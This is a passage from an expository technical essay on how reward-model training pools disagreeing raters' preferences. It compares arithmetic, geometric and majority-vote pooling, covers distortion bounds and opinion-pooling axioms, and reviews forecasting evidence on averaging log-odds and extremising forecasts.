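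The two rules don't always conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except in some unusual cases, the fitted reward ranks responses by mean utility if individual deviations from the mean are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that these deviations are symmetric, so for every rater who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. On any single pair, the response with the higher mean reward then also wins more than half of the labels. Their "sign estimator" therefore trains the reward to predict only the winner of each comparison, not the percentage of labels it wins.

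They tested it on 200 simulated people built from real survey respondents' answers. GPT-4o-mini supplied each one's probabilities for 43,834 pairs of responses. Disagreement with the choices favoured by the true mean utility fell from about 12% under ordinary training to 8%. This is encouraging because the simulated population didn't satisfy the symmetry condition exactly. But the method can't help when opinion is lopsided, as in the comparison example, where the sign estimator also picks A because A wins 52.2% of the labels.

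### Merging labels before training

The analysis so far assumes that each label enters the training data separately. When several raters judge the same pair, developers often merge their labels before training, and how they merge them changes the rule for combining judgments.

When raters disagree, reward-model training commonly uses the majority vote. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce the raters' judgments to a single winner per pair and treat the rest as noise. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that a 3–2 vote then counts as much as a 5–0 vote. In the Borda theorem, majority voting replaces each average probability with 1 or 0, so a response's score becomes the share of its pairwise contests that it wins. Social choice theorists call this scoring method the Copeland rule.

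Suppose three raters rank A first, B second and C third, while two others rank B first, C second and A third. A beats both rivals by 3 to 2, so the Copeland rule picks A. The Borda score picks B, at 0.7 against 0.6 for A, because it counts the size of each win and all five raters put B above C. Majority voting removes that information by recording a 5-to-0 win the same way as a 3-to-2 win.

When each comparison is labelled only with the majority winner, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards grows. Only regularisation or stopping training early keeps that gap finite. The reward model can therefore assign a high probability to a preference that only 52% of raters shared.

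Some developers instead discard pairs on which raters split. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe filtering or down-weighting contested items as part of current practice, alongside training on the majority label. It looks like harmless cleaning, but it can reverse the result. In the comparison example, suppose the same five raters each vote once on a large number of pairs like this one:

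| What the developer keeps | Share of kept labels that favour A | Fitted reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Every label | 52% | A |
| The majority label of each vote | 57% | A |
| Only unanimous votes | 11% | B |

All five raters choose A with probability 0.65⁴ × 0.01, and all five choose B with probability 0.35⁴ × 0.99. The ratio of these probabilities is the product of the raters' odds. Its fifth root is the geometric mean of those odds, 0.65, so keeping only unanimous votes restores geometric pooling. Shirali and colleagues prove this in general and base a training method on it, dividing the resulting reward by the number of rater types to recover the mean.

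The method discards most of the data, since only 1.7% of the votes in this example are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types of rater, no loss function in a broad class that trains the policy directly can both use the contested votes and recover the mean reward. The method also needs one rater of every type on every pair. If each panel were instead five random draws from a large population with the same mix of views, 61% of the unanimous votes would favour A.

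The method was tested on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated types of rater who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The learned reward agreed with the true mean reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on randomly assigned labels. Ordinary training did fairly well here, so the large reversals in small examples are a poor guide to how it ranks the average pair.

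If a dataset has numerical scores, a third way to merge judgments is to average them, as the first release of HelpSteer2 did. When a developer turns the mean scores into comparison labels, the winner can differ from the majority's choice. In the rating example, A wins under both methods. If the fifth rater had given B a 10 instead of an 8, B's mean would be 5.2 against 5.0 for A, so B would win on average rating even though four of the five raters would still prefer A.

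Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains some comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful response and others in which they chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that a single reward trained on all of it pools the two criteria as if they were two groups of voters. The result also depends on which raters a developer includes. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed raters who answered inconsistently from the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These shifts come from the choice of raters alone, before any choice between arithmetic and geometric rules.

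Huang and colleagues propose estimating how reliable each rater is and giving contested pairs less influence. Their method assumes that every pair has a true winner, so it suits disagreements about facts better than disagreements about taste.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

With one anonymous label per rater, a developer cannot recover the mean reward by correcting the fitted one. The five raters in the comparison example produce labels that favour A 52.2% of the time, and so would five like-minded raters who each prefer A with probability 0.522. But the mean reward gap is 0.42 in favour of B in the first population and 0.09 in favour of A in the second. Because the labels have the same distribution, no amount of data can show which population supplied them.

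Averaging labels across raters loses the intensity of their preferences, because a few strong preferences and many weak ones can produce the same label frequencies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the average reward can't be recovered from the labels when raters always choose the response they like better. Shirali and colleagues prove the same for any model in which the probability of choosing a response varies continuously with the reward gap. Halpern and colleagues identify the one exception, a choice probability that rises linearly with the reward gap, because averaging probabilities is then the same as averaging rewards.

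Shirali and colleagues show that the variance V in their correction can't be estimated from anonymous data either, at least by methods that minimise an average loss, as nearly all machine learning does. So even the approximate correction can't be made with such data.

### Linking labels to raters

Disagreement can be measured when some pairs of labels are known to come from the same person. In the comparison example, if a random rater judges the pair twice, independently, the chance of choosing A both times is 0.338. For two different random raters, it is 0.522², or 0.272. Among the five like-minded raters, the two chances are equal. The difference between these chances measures how much raters disagree, and Shirali and colleagues use it to estimate V. They train a model to predict pairs of labels from the same rater, then add the correction to DPO.

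Their estimate treats σ as a straight line near the mean, which is very inaccurate for a rater as extreme as the fifth. In the comparison example, it gives a variance of about 1.1, while the true value is 4.35. This may partly explain why a correction stronger than the theoretical one worked better in their simulations.

A developer can learn much more from linked labels if raters' preferences have a simple structure. Halpern and colleagues report two such results for rewards that are linear in a response's features, one by Chidambaram and colleagues for Bradley–Terry raters and one by Ge and colleagues for raters who choose without noise. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of rater types, but one is not. A developer could then compute the mean reward or any other combination of the raters' utilities, including a Nash product once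 the fallback points are set. These results depend largely on the linear structure, which relates raters' judgments on different pairs. On a single pair, two labels per rater determine only the mean and variance of the raters' choice probabilities.

Even when unlimited data would identify a quantity, a finite dataset may not give a good estimate of it. Aouad and colleagues simulated 4,000 raters with five labels each and used an algorithm to sort the raters into groups with separate rewards. Using two groups worked better than a single pooled reward, but using three or five worked worse than using two. The sign estimator outperformed all of these without using rater identities.

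### How much welfare can the pooled fit lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the result can be if the mean can't be recovered exactly. They define a method's "distortion" as the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that users may get a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

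Every rater's utility lies between 0 and 1, and the probability of preferring x to y is

σ( β × (u(x) − u(y)) )

The parameter β sets how noisy the raters' choices are, with higher values meaning less noise. It equals the log-odds that a rater prefers an item worth 1 to an item worth 0.

When each rater supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

K = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

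Without a KL penalty, ordinary reward learning chooses the response with the highest Borda score, and its distortion is at most K². For large β, its distortion is also at least about β, which is twice the best possible guarantee. Nash learning from human feedback, which optimises a policy against pairwise preferences without reducing them to a single reward, achieves a distortion of K.

| β | Probability of preferring utility 1 to utility 0 | Best guarantee of any rule (K) | Upper bound for ordinary reward learning (K²) |
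|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 5.0 | 25 |

K compares the slope of σ at zero with its average slope out to β, so it measures how far σ departs from a straight line. The population that forces this loss resembles the comparison example. With β = 5, about 20% of raters have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for every other response, while the other 80% have utility 0 for the special response and 0.1 for every other response. The labels split evenly for every pair of responses, so the data don't distinguish the special response from the rest, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other response is 0.08.

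Noise in individual choices helps here because a noisy rater picks the better response more often when the gap between the two is larger, so the labels carry some information about strength of preference. As β grows, raters become more consistent and the labels carry less of this information. With perfectly consistent raters, the distortion of the Borda rule has no upper limit.

The KL penalty makes the guarantee much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c, in which nearly all the comparisons involve c. A tiny minority loves b, which lifts b's win rate against c slightly above a's, so b gets a higher reward than a. But most raters get a little utility from a and none from b. The starting model almost never produces c, and the penalty keeps it that way, so training effectively chooses between a and b, and it favors b. The loss in this construction grows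 exponentially with β. The construction relies on a large mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model produces. The exponential result doesn't apply when developers sample the compared responses from the starting model itself, and the worst-case distortion in that setting is still an open question.

These bounds assume unlimited comparisons, one prompt at a time, a policy that can take any form and the same β for all raters. They are also worst-case bounds, so they give little information about typical losses. The most important assumption is the common scale from 0 to 1, which limits how much any one rater can gain or lose. Aouad and colleagues show that without it, the average loss can grow without limit. If 70% of raters gain 1 from an option and 30% lose M, the pooled fit recommends the option however large M is, because the 70% alone bring its average probability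 to 0.51. At M = 10, the average loss across raters is 2.3, and it keeps growing with M.

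## Which rules for pooling probabilities handle evidence consistently?

Ordinary training averages raters' probabilities, while averaging separately fitted rewards pools the probabilities geometrically. Statisticians and philosophers who study how to pool expert opinions about facts usually state axioms and work out which rules satisfy them. Geometric pooling handles new evidence consistently, but its result can depend on how the options are grouped. Averaging probabilities has the opposite strength and weakness. With three or more options, the only rules with both strengths are those that copy a single rater.

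### The axioms

Each rater spreads a total probability of 1 over a list of options. An event is any set of options, such as "the answer is either X or Y". The table lists the main axioms, most of which Dietrich and List discuss, and the results for three or more options.

| Axiom | Requirement | Averaging | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | If all raters have identical probabilities for everything, the group has them too | Yes | Yes |
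| Unanimity on events | If all raters give one event the same probability, so does the group | Yes | No |
| Eventwise independence | The group's probability for an event depends only on the raters' probabilities for that event | Yes | No |
| Agreement under merging | Merging options before or after pooling gives the same result | Yes | No |
| External Bayesianity | Updating on shared evidence before or after pooling gives the same result | No | Yes |

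With only two options, geometric pooling passes every test in the table, so the axioms don't conflict in a single comparison between two responses. They start to conflict when there are three or more responses.

### Merging options

Suppose two raters assign probabilities to two paraphrases of one answer and to a rival answer. Both raters give the paraphrases a total of 0.80, but each prefers a different paraphrase.

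| | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Rival | Answer in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rater 2 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Averaging probabilities | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.238 | 0.762 |

The geometric means are 0.32 for each paraphrase and 0.20 for the rival. Dividing each by their total, 0.84, gives the bottom row. If the developer had merged the paraphrases first, both raters would have assigned the answer a probability of 0.80, and geometric pooling would have kept that value.

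The answer loses probability because the raters disagree about its wording. If both raters split the 0.80 evenly between the wordings, geometric pooling would leave the answer at 0.80. If they split it 0.79 to 0.01 in opposite directions, the answer would fall to 0.47, below a rival to which both raters give only 0.20. Near-duplicate responses cause a similar problem in reward learning.

Averaging avoids this because sums come out the same in any order. Dietrich and List report a theorem from the early 1980s that makes the link exact: with three or more options, averaging with a fixed weight for each rater is the only rule that satisfies both unanimity and eventwise independence. Under eventwise independence, some function D turns the raters' probabilities for an event into the group's probability, and unanimity implies that D is the same for every event. If A and B cannot both be true, the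 group's probability for "A or B" must be the sum of its probabilities for each. So

D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y)

where x and y list the raters' probabilities for A and for B. The only functions that do this and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, and unanimity makes the weights add up to one. A rater's weight also has to be the same for every event. If a developer gives a chemist more weight on some events than on others, the group's probabilities may no longer add up.

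Agreement under merging is equivalent to eventwise independence. Dietrich and List see a practical benefit in this axiom, since nobody can shift the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of possibilities. But they doubt that it suits artificial combinations of events. The raters' separate views on snow and on wind seem relevant to the group's probability for "snow or wind", but eventwise independence rules out using them. This objection has little force for paraphrases, because there the merged event is more natural than its artificial parts.

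### Updating on evidence

To update by Bayes' rule, a rater multiplies each option's probability by the likelihood of the evidence if that option were true, then rescales the results to sum to one. External Bayesianity applies when all raters see the same evidence and agree on these likelihoods.

This example uses the same numbers as the merging example, but the options are three competing answers to a factual question, X, Y and Z. When a reliable source rules out X, rater 1's probability for Y rises from 0.16 to 0.16/0.36 ≈ 0.444, and rater 2's rises from 0.64 to 0.64/0.84 ≈ 0.762.

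| Group's probability for Y | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 0.603 | 0.667 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.615 | 0.615 |

Geometric pooling gives the same result whether the raters update on evidence before pooling or the group updates afterwards. If every rater multiplies an option's probability by the same likelihood, the geometric mean is multiplied by that likelihood too. Each rater then rescales their probabilities to sum to one, but a rater's rescaling constant is the same for every option, so it cancels when the pooled probabilities are rescaled.

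Averaging fails because applying Bayes' rule to an average also changes how much each rater counts. Rater 1 gave the evidence a probability of 0.36, and rater 2 gave it 0.84. Updating the average therefore weights their updated views 0.3 and 0.7, while averaging their updated views weights them equally. A developer could remove the inconsistency by reweighting raters according to how well they predicted each piece of evidence, but that requires a record of their predictions.

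Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, show how this inconsistency can cost a group money. Their example is a company board that bets according to its members' average probabilities. Half the members give an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other half reverse these figures. Everyone considers the two outcomes independent. A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of that at 5/9, so its expected payout is about $20,560, and the board accepts.

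The anvil factory then fails, and the broker offers another bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The members' average probability of that is 1/2, so the bet looks worth $18,500, and the board accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will collect $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory fails, so it loses $1,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, a mirror-image bet would have led to the same loss.

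The board would have refused the later bet if it had updated its original averaged distribution, which gives the balloon factory only a 4/9 chance of failing once the anvil factory has failed. With geometric pooling, the board avoids the certain loss by refusing the opening bet instead, even though every member favours it. Geometric pooling gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2, too low for the board to accept the bet.

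A reward model isn't used for betting, so for RLHF the dependence on timing matters more than the betting losses. Dietrich and List warn that under any pooling rule that violates external Bayesianity, someone who controls when raters learn a fact could steer the result.

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain technical conditions, geometric pooling with fixed weights is the only externally Bayesian rule. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all the externally Bayesian rules, which include versions of geometric pooling whose weights depend on the raters' opinions. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions that single out fixed weights too technical to be compelling.

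Russell and colleagues derive geometric pooling from weaker assumptions. They require consistency only for evidence that rules options out, and they add continuity (tiny changes in opinion never make the group's view jump) and neutrality (relabelling the options makes no difference). Their proof resembles the one for averaging. Consistent updating implies that the group's probability ratio for two options depends only on the raters' ratios for those options. The ratio of X to Z is the ratio of X to Y times the ratio of Y to Z, and logarithms turn these products into sums. The only continuous functions that preserve these sums are weighted sums of logarithms, which amount to geometric pooling. Equal treatment of raters and unanimity then set each weight to 1/n.

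### Why no rule passes every test

Russell and colleagues also prove that a rule with both eventwise independence and consistent updating must be a dictatorship, in which the group always adopts the same rater's view. The result assumes that there are at least two raters and three options, that the rule works for any opinions the raters might have, and that it outputs a single probability distribution.

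The proof starts with events that every rater considers impossible. Learning that such an event is false changes no rater's view, so it cannot change the group's view, and the group must also give the event zero probability. Among rules that satisfy eventwise independence, only weighted averages guarantee this. The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. For a weighted average to update consistently, though, the average of these products would have to equal the product of the averages, and in general that happens only when one rater has all the weight.

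Dropping eventwise independence does not save unanimity on events. Suppose a rule treats all raters alike and all options alike, and two raters give X, Y and Z these probabilities:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Rater 2 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

Both raters give Z a probability of 2/7, so unanimity on events requires the group to do the same, and symmetry splits the rest equally, with 5/14 each for X and Y. If evidence then rules out X, the group's updated probability for Y is 5/9. But one rater's updated probabilities for Y and Z are 2/3 and 1/3, and the other's are 1/3 and 2/3. Symmetry therefore requires the group to give Y 1/2, and no rule can give Y both 5/9 and 1/2. Russell and colleagues show that, for two raters, the conflict remains even if the rule may treat options differently.

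One way to avoid the problem is to stop assuming that the group must have a single probability distribution. Stewart and Ojea Quintana argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* that this assumption is not always appropriate. But dropping it does not help a developer whose reward model must give each response one score. Replacing probabilities with yes-or-no judgments makes matters worse because, according to *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, the kinds of axioms that lead to averaging for probabilities lead to dictatorship for binary judgments.

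### The zero veto

In their survey *Combining Probability Distributions*, Genest and Zidek (1986) call zeros vetoes because, under geometric pooling, one rater's zero rules an option out. If every option gets a zero from someone, the geometric means are all zero and the rule produces no distribution. Under averaging, an option keeps a nonzero probability as long as at least one rater gives it some chance.

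With many raters, a zero has a very different effect from a tiny probability. If 99 out of 100 raters give one of two options a probability of 0.9, the last rater would have to give it a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴ to bring the pooled probability below one half. An exact zero would make the pooled probability zero.

Nobody holds views that extreme about chatbot responses, but zeros can get into the data by accident. Suppose the fifth rater in the comparison example rejects A in all ten comparisons. The raw frequency is 0, so a developer has to smooth it before pooling geometrically. Adding one imaginary choice for each response gives 1/12, or 0.083, and geometric pooling favours A, but adding half a choice for each gives 0.045, and geometric pooling favours B. With so few raters, the amount of smoothing can decide which response wins, though few people would think to question it.

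### Recovering the evidence behind opinions

The veto seems more reasonable when people assign zero probability because of something they know. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who start with the same probabilities for two tosses of a coin. One then sees the first toss land heads (H), and the other sees the second land tails (T).

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
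| Shared starting view | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| After seeing heads on the first toss | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| After seeing tails on the second toss | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Averaging probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Geometric pooling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the two observers have enough evidence to be certain of HT, and geometric pooling gives that answer. Averaging leaves two thirds of the probability on sequences that one of them has ruled out.

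Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, prove that this holds generally under strong assumptions. They assume that all raters begin with the same prior, which gives every option a nonzero probability. Each rater learns only true information that rules options out, updates by Bayes' rule and reports a probability for every option. Under these assumptions, geometric pooling yields the shared prior updated on everyone's combined evidence. Among the options that nobody has ruled out, each rater's probabilities are the prior times a constant, so their geometric mean is proportional to the prior. Every other option gets a zero from at least one rater, so its pooled probability is zero. Arithmetic averaging gives the right answer only if all the raters learned the same thing.

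Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that this gives geometric pooling only limited support, because the result depends entirely on the zeros. Harmonic pooling, which relies on reciprocals, passes the same test. So does a rule that uses nothing from a colleague's report except which options have a zero. They also point out that a colleague who reports a probability for every possible sequence has already revealed the evidence, so it would be easier to ask for the evidence itself. If the two people start from different priors, geometric pooling also blends those priors, which someone who wanted only the other's evidence may not welcome. Raters of chatbot responses rarely share a prior or hold evidence that rules a response out completely, so the theorem has little bearing on them.

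Pettigrew and Weisberg give a better argument, using cases where no probability is zero. Suppose two people with the same prior want to know how biased a coin is. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, which suggests the coin is fair. Averaging their probabilities for each possible bias produces two peaks, one near 0.7 and one near 0.3, with little in between. Geometric pooling produces a single peak at 0.5, the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, so it peaks in the right place but counts only half the evidence.

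With 50 people, geometric pooling counts only a fiftieth of the evidence. In simulations by the philosopher Igor Douven, groups of 50 agents tossed coins privately and then pooled their views geometrically. The agents did better when they overreacted to their own tosses than when they followed Bayes' rule. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain that overreacting partly made up for the evidence lost in pooling.

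Multiplying the probabilities without taking a root keeps all the evidence. Dietrich and List recommend this rule, called multiplicative pooling, when each rater has private information. If three experts start at 0.5 and independent evidence takes each of them to 0.9, their combined odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, a probability of 0.999. Averaging and geometric pooling would both leave the group at 0.9. Dietrich and List reserve geometric pooling for raters who have the same information but interpret it differently. Raters who all read the same two responses and look nothing up are roughly in that position.

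Multiplicative pooling counts earlier evidence twice when someone pools with the same person twice. However, Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Jeffrey Pooling* that it is the only standard rule for which the order of consulting people makes no difference, provided that each revised opinion carries over to related questions in a standard way. With averaging and geometric pooling, the order can matter.

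### Accuracy

The best-known accuracy argument for averaging uses squared error, the square of the distance between an estimate and the truth. The squared error of the average estimate equals the raters' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. So whenever raters disagree, their average has a lower squared error than the expected squared error of a randomly chosen rater. The blog post *Aggregating for accuracy* proves that, conversely, any other way of combining the estimates does worse than picking a rater at random for some possible true values.

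The converse allows the true values to be any numbers, but a claim is either true or false, so its true value must be 1 or 0. With that restriction, averaging is no longer the only safe choice. If the comparison example is treated as a question of fact, any group probability between 0.458 and 0.581 beats a random rater whether A or B is correct. Geometric pooling gives 0.396, which is outside that range.

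The logarithmic score, the log of the probability given to the true outcome, favours geometric pooling instead. The table shows how much each rule improves on the average rater in the comparison example.

| | If A is correct | If B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error: averaging probabilities | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Squared error: geometric pooling | −0.071 | 0.182 |
| Logarithmic score: averaging probabilities | 0.62 | 0.10 |
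| Logarithmic score: geometric pooling | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Each rule gives the same improvement in both cases under its own measure, which makes its worst case as good as possible. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* establishes this pairing of rule and measure for a broad class of scores. If a forecaster pays experts according to a score and is paid by the same score for the pooled forecast, using the matching pool maximises the forecaster's worst-case profit.

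Pooling rules also pair with measures of error when raters' probabilities don't add up to one. *Aggregating incoherent credences* (2017) compares correcting each rater before pooling with correcting the pooled result. The order makes no difference for averaging if the correction minimises squared distance, or for geometric pooling if it minimises a form of KL divergence. An accuracy argument for either rule therefore needs a reason to prefer that rule's measure of error. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does, so it suits cases where near-certainty in a falsehood does the most damage.

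Averaging also has a Bayesian defence. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) considers a decision maker who treats experts' probabilities as data and has specified only their expected values. If the decision maker also accepts a consistency condition, Bayes' theorem gives a weighted sum of the experts' probabilities and the decision maker's own. This approach suits a developer who knows little about how raters' errors are related.

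### When raters want different things

The accuracy arguments do not apply to differences in taste. Dietrich and List, who consider only opinions about facts, hold that averaging can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of reaching the truth. Under eventwise independence, the group's view on a question depends only on the raters' views on that question, much as in a vote. This fairness argument holds even when there is no true answer, so it can be extended to matters of taste.

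Consistent updating is still useful when the probabilities describe choices. Under the Plackett–Luce model, withdrawing a response changes a rater's choice probabilities in the same way as evidence that rules it out. Geometric pooling keeps the group's odds between the remaining responses the same, but averaging can change them. In the updating example, withdrawing X changes the group's odds of Y against Z from 2 to about 1.5 under averaging, although no rater has changed their mind about either.

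## What do forecasting records show about the two means?

When people forecast events, averaging their log-odds has usually been slightly more accurate than averaging their probabilities. With AI forecasters, neither method is consistently more accurate. Much of the difference with human forecasters arises because pooled forecasts are too close to 50%, which a developer can correct under either method by moving them further from 50%. That correction doesn't change which of two responses is rated higher, so the forecasting evidence is more useful for pooling raters' opinions about facts than for pooling their tastes.

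### How forecasts are scored

A forecaster gives an event a probability p, and later the event either happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0). The Brier score is the squared error

(p − y)²

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Log loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, or −log of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better here too, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.69.

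Under both scores, a forecaster who thinks an event has probability q gets the best expected result by reporting q, but log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. If the forecast had been 0.01%, the Brier score would hardly have changed, but the log loss would have doubled to 9.2.

### Human forecasters

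Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, compared pooling rules on the forecasts of more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. Averaging log-odds had a better Brier score than averaging probabilities or taking the median. Extremising the pooled forecast, which means pushing it away from 0.5, did better still. This is usually done by multiplying the forecast's log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 2.5, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.89.

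The forecasting website Metaculus provides a larger set of questions. The table covers 899 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by around the end of 2021, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily than old ones.

| Rule | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Averaging log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Averaging probabilities, then extremising (a = 1.60) | 0.112 | 0.355 |
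| Averaging log-odds, then extremising (a = 1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |

Averaging log-odds beats averaging probabilities by 0.006 on the Brier score, but only by 0.001 once both are extremised. Most of its advantage on these questions therefore seems to come from producing more confident forecasts. If all the forecasts are on the same side of 0.5, averaging their log-odds gives a probability at least as far from 0.5 as averaging their probabilities does, so it already extremises to some extent. The values of a in the table are those that worked best on these same questions, so a forecaster choosing them in advance would probably have gained less.

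Too much extremising can make forecasts worse. On a slightly smaller set of 847 Metaculus questions, extremising averaged log-odds by a factor of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the log loss from 0.370 to 0.386.

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of "yes" without rescaling scored 0.114 on those 847 questions, slightly better than averaging log-odds. But the result of this rule depends on how the question is worded. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 give "yes" a probability of 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for "no". If the question is reversed, the same forecasts give the original "no" a probability of 0.4. Leaving out the rescaling lowers the probability of whichever answer the question calls "yes", and Metaculus forecasters at the time tended to overestimate that probability. The rule lost its advantage when it was applied to the probabilities of "no", and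 in a later rerun even the "yes" version no longer beat averaging log-odds.

Giving recent forecasts extra weight mattered more than the choice of mean. Averaging log-odds without that weighting scored 0.130, which is worse than averaging probabilities with it.

### Why extremising helps

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) starts from the fact that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the best available forecast is 0.90, and two forecasters miss it by the same amount in opposite directions on the log-odds scale, one reporting 0.985 and the other 0.549. Their average probability is 0.77, because the low forecast is much further from 0.90 in probability than the high one. Averaging their log-odds gives 0.90 again. The same curvature in the conversion from log-odds to probability pulls an ordinary reward model's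 fitted probability towards one half when raters disagree.

Their other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. Someone with a single piece of evidence sensibly gives a probability closer to 50%, since the evidence they haven't seen might support the opposite conclusion. If many people do this while relying on different evidence, the group has reason to be more confident than any of its members. Neither averaging the log-odds nor taking the median corrects for this. In the model that Baron and colleagues use, missing information multiplies each forecaster's log-odds by some c below 1, so multiplying the log-odds by a = 1/c undoes this.

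The paper illustrates its model with data from the first year of a forecasting project in which nearly 2,000 people answered questions about international events. For each of 80 questions with two possible outcomes, it groups forecasters by self-rated expertise.

| Forecasts pooled | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
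| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both reasons. The median needs less extremising than the mean because the ends of the scale don't distort it, and the experts' forecasts need less than the others', presumably because the experts are missing less information. Baron and colleagues describe the paper by Satopää and colleagues as a companion to theirs, and the two teams share four members, so the results aren't fully independent. Baron and colleagues also report cases where the best a was below 1 because the forecasts were already too extreme.

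Pushing a combined forecast away from 50% makes sense only if the forecasters started at 50%. Suppose two experts collect independent evidence and each arrives at 25%. If they both started at 50%, each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, and their combined forecast should be 10%. If they both started at 10%, however, each has found evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, and their combined forecast should be 50%.

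*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) proves a result about extremising away from such a starting point, or prior. In its introductory example, GDP has historically grown by 3% a year, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average prediction of 1.3% is below the 3% prior, so extremising lowers it further, to 0.5% with a factor of 1.5.

A rule's score is its reduction in squared error relative to reporting the prior, as a share of the reduction possible with all the experts' information. The aim is to find the rule with the highest worst-case score. With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees a score of at least 0.20, under a weaker condition on what the experts know. Averaging guarantees 0.336, and averaging and then extremising guarantees 0.412. In the last rule, the extremising factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts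 grows.

The guarantees for averaging and extremising require that the experts' information has diminishing returns, so that each additional piece is worth less when more is already known. Without a condition like this, no rule can guarantee anything. For example, if two experts each see one fair coin toss and are asked whether the tosses differ, each can only answer 50%, although together they know the answer.

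The theorem also concerns estimates of a quantity, and the rule averages them arithmetically, so the theorem supports extremising but not the use of log-odds. Applying it to log-odds is a guess by analogy, though the guess did well on the 899 Metaculus questions. Extremising away from 50% by the theorem's factor scored 0.111. Extremising away from 36%, the share of those questions that resolved "yes", scored 0.106, but nobody could have known that share exactly in advance.

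### AI forecasters

Comparisons of AI forecasters are more mixed. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Manifold, without letting them search the internet. Of these questions, 94 resolved after every model's training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. On those 94, averaging all 15 probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.313, against 0.343 for the median (lower is better). Douven reports the log-odds results separately for the ten larger models, which ran in the cloud, and the five smaller ones. Averaging probabilities scored better than averaging log-odds in both groups, with 0.312 against 0.360 for the larger models and 0.340 against 0.378 for the smaller ones.

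All these scores are worse than 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 every time. The models were confident about questions they knew little about, so the rule that stayed closer to 0.5 scored less badly. This is the opposite of the Metaculus result, and it suggests that the better mean depends largely on whether the forecasters are too cautious or too confident.

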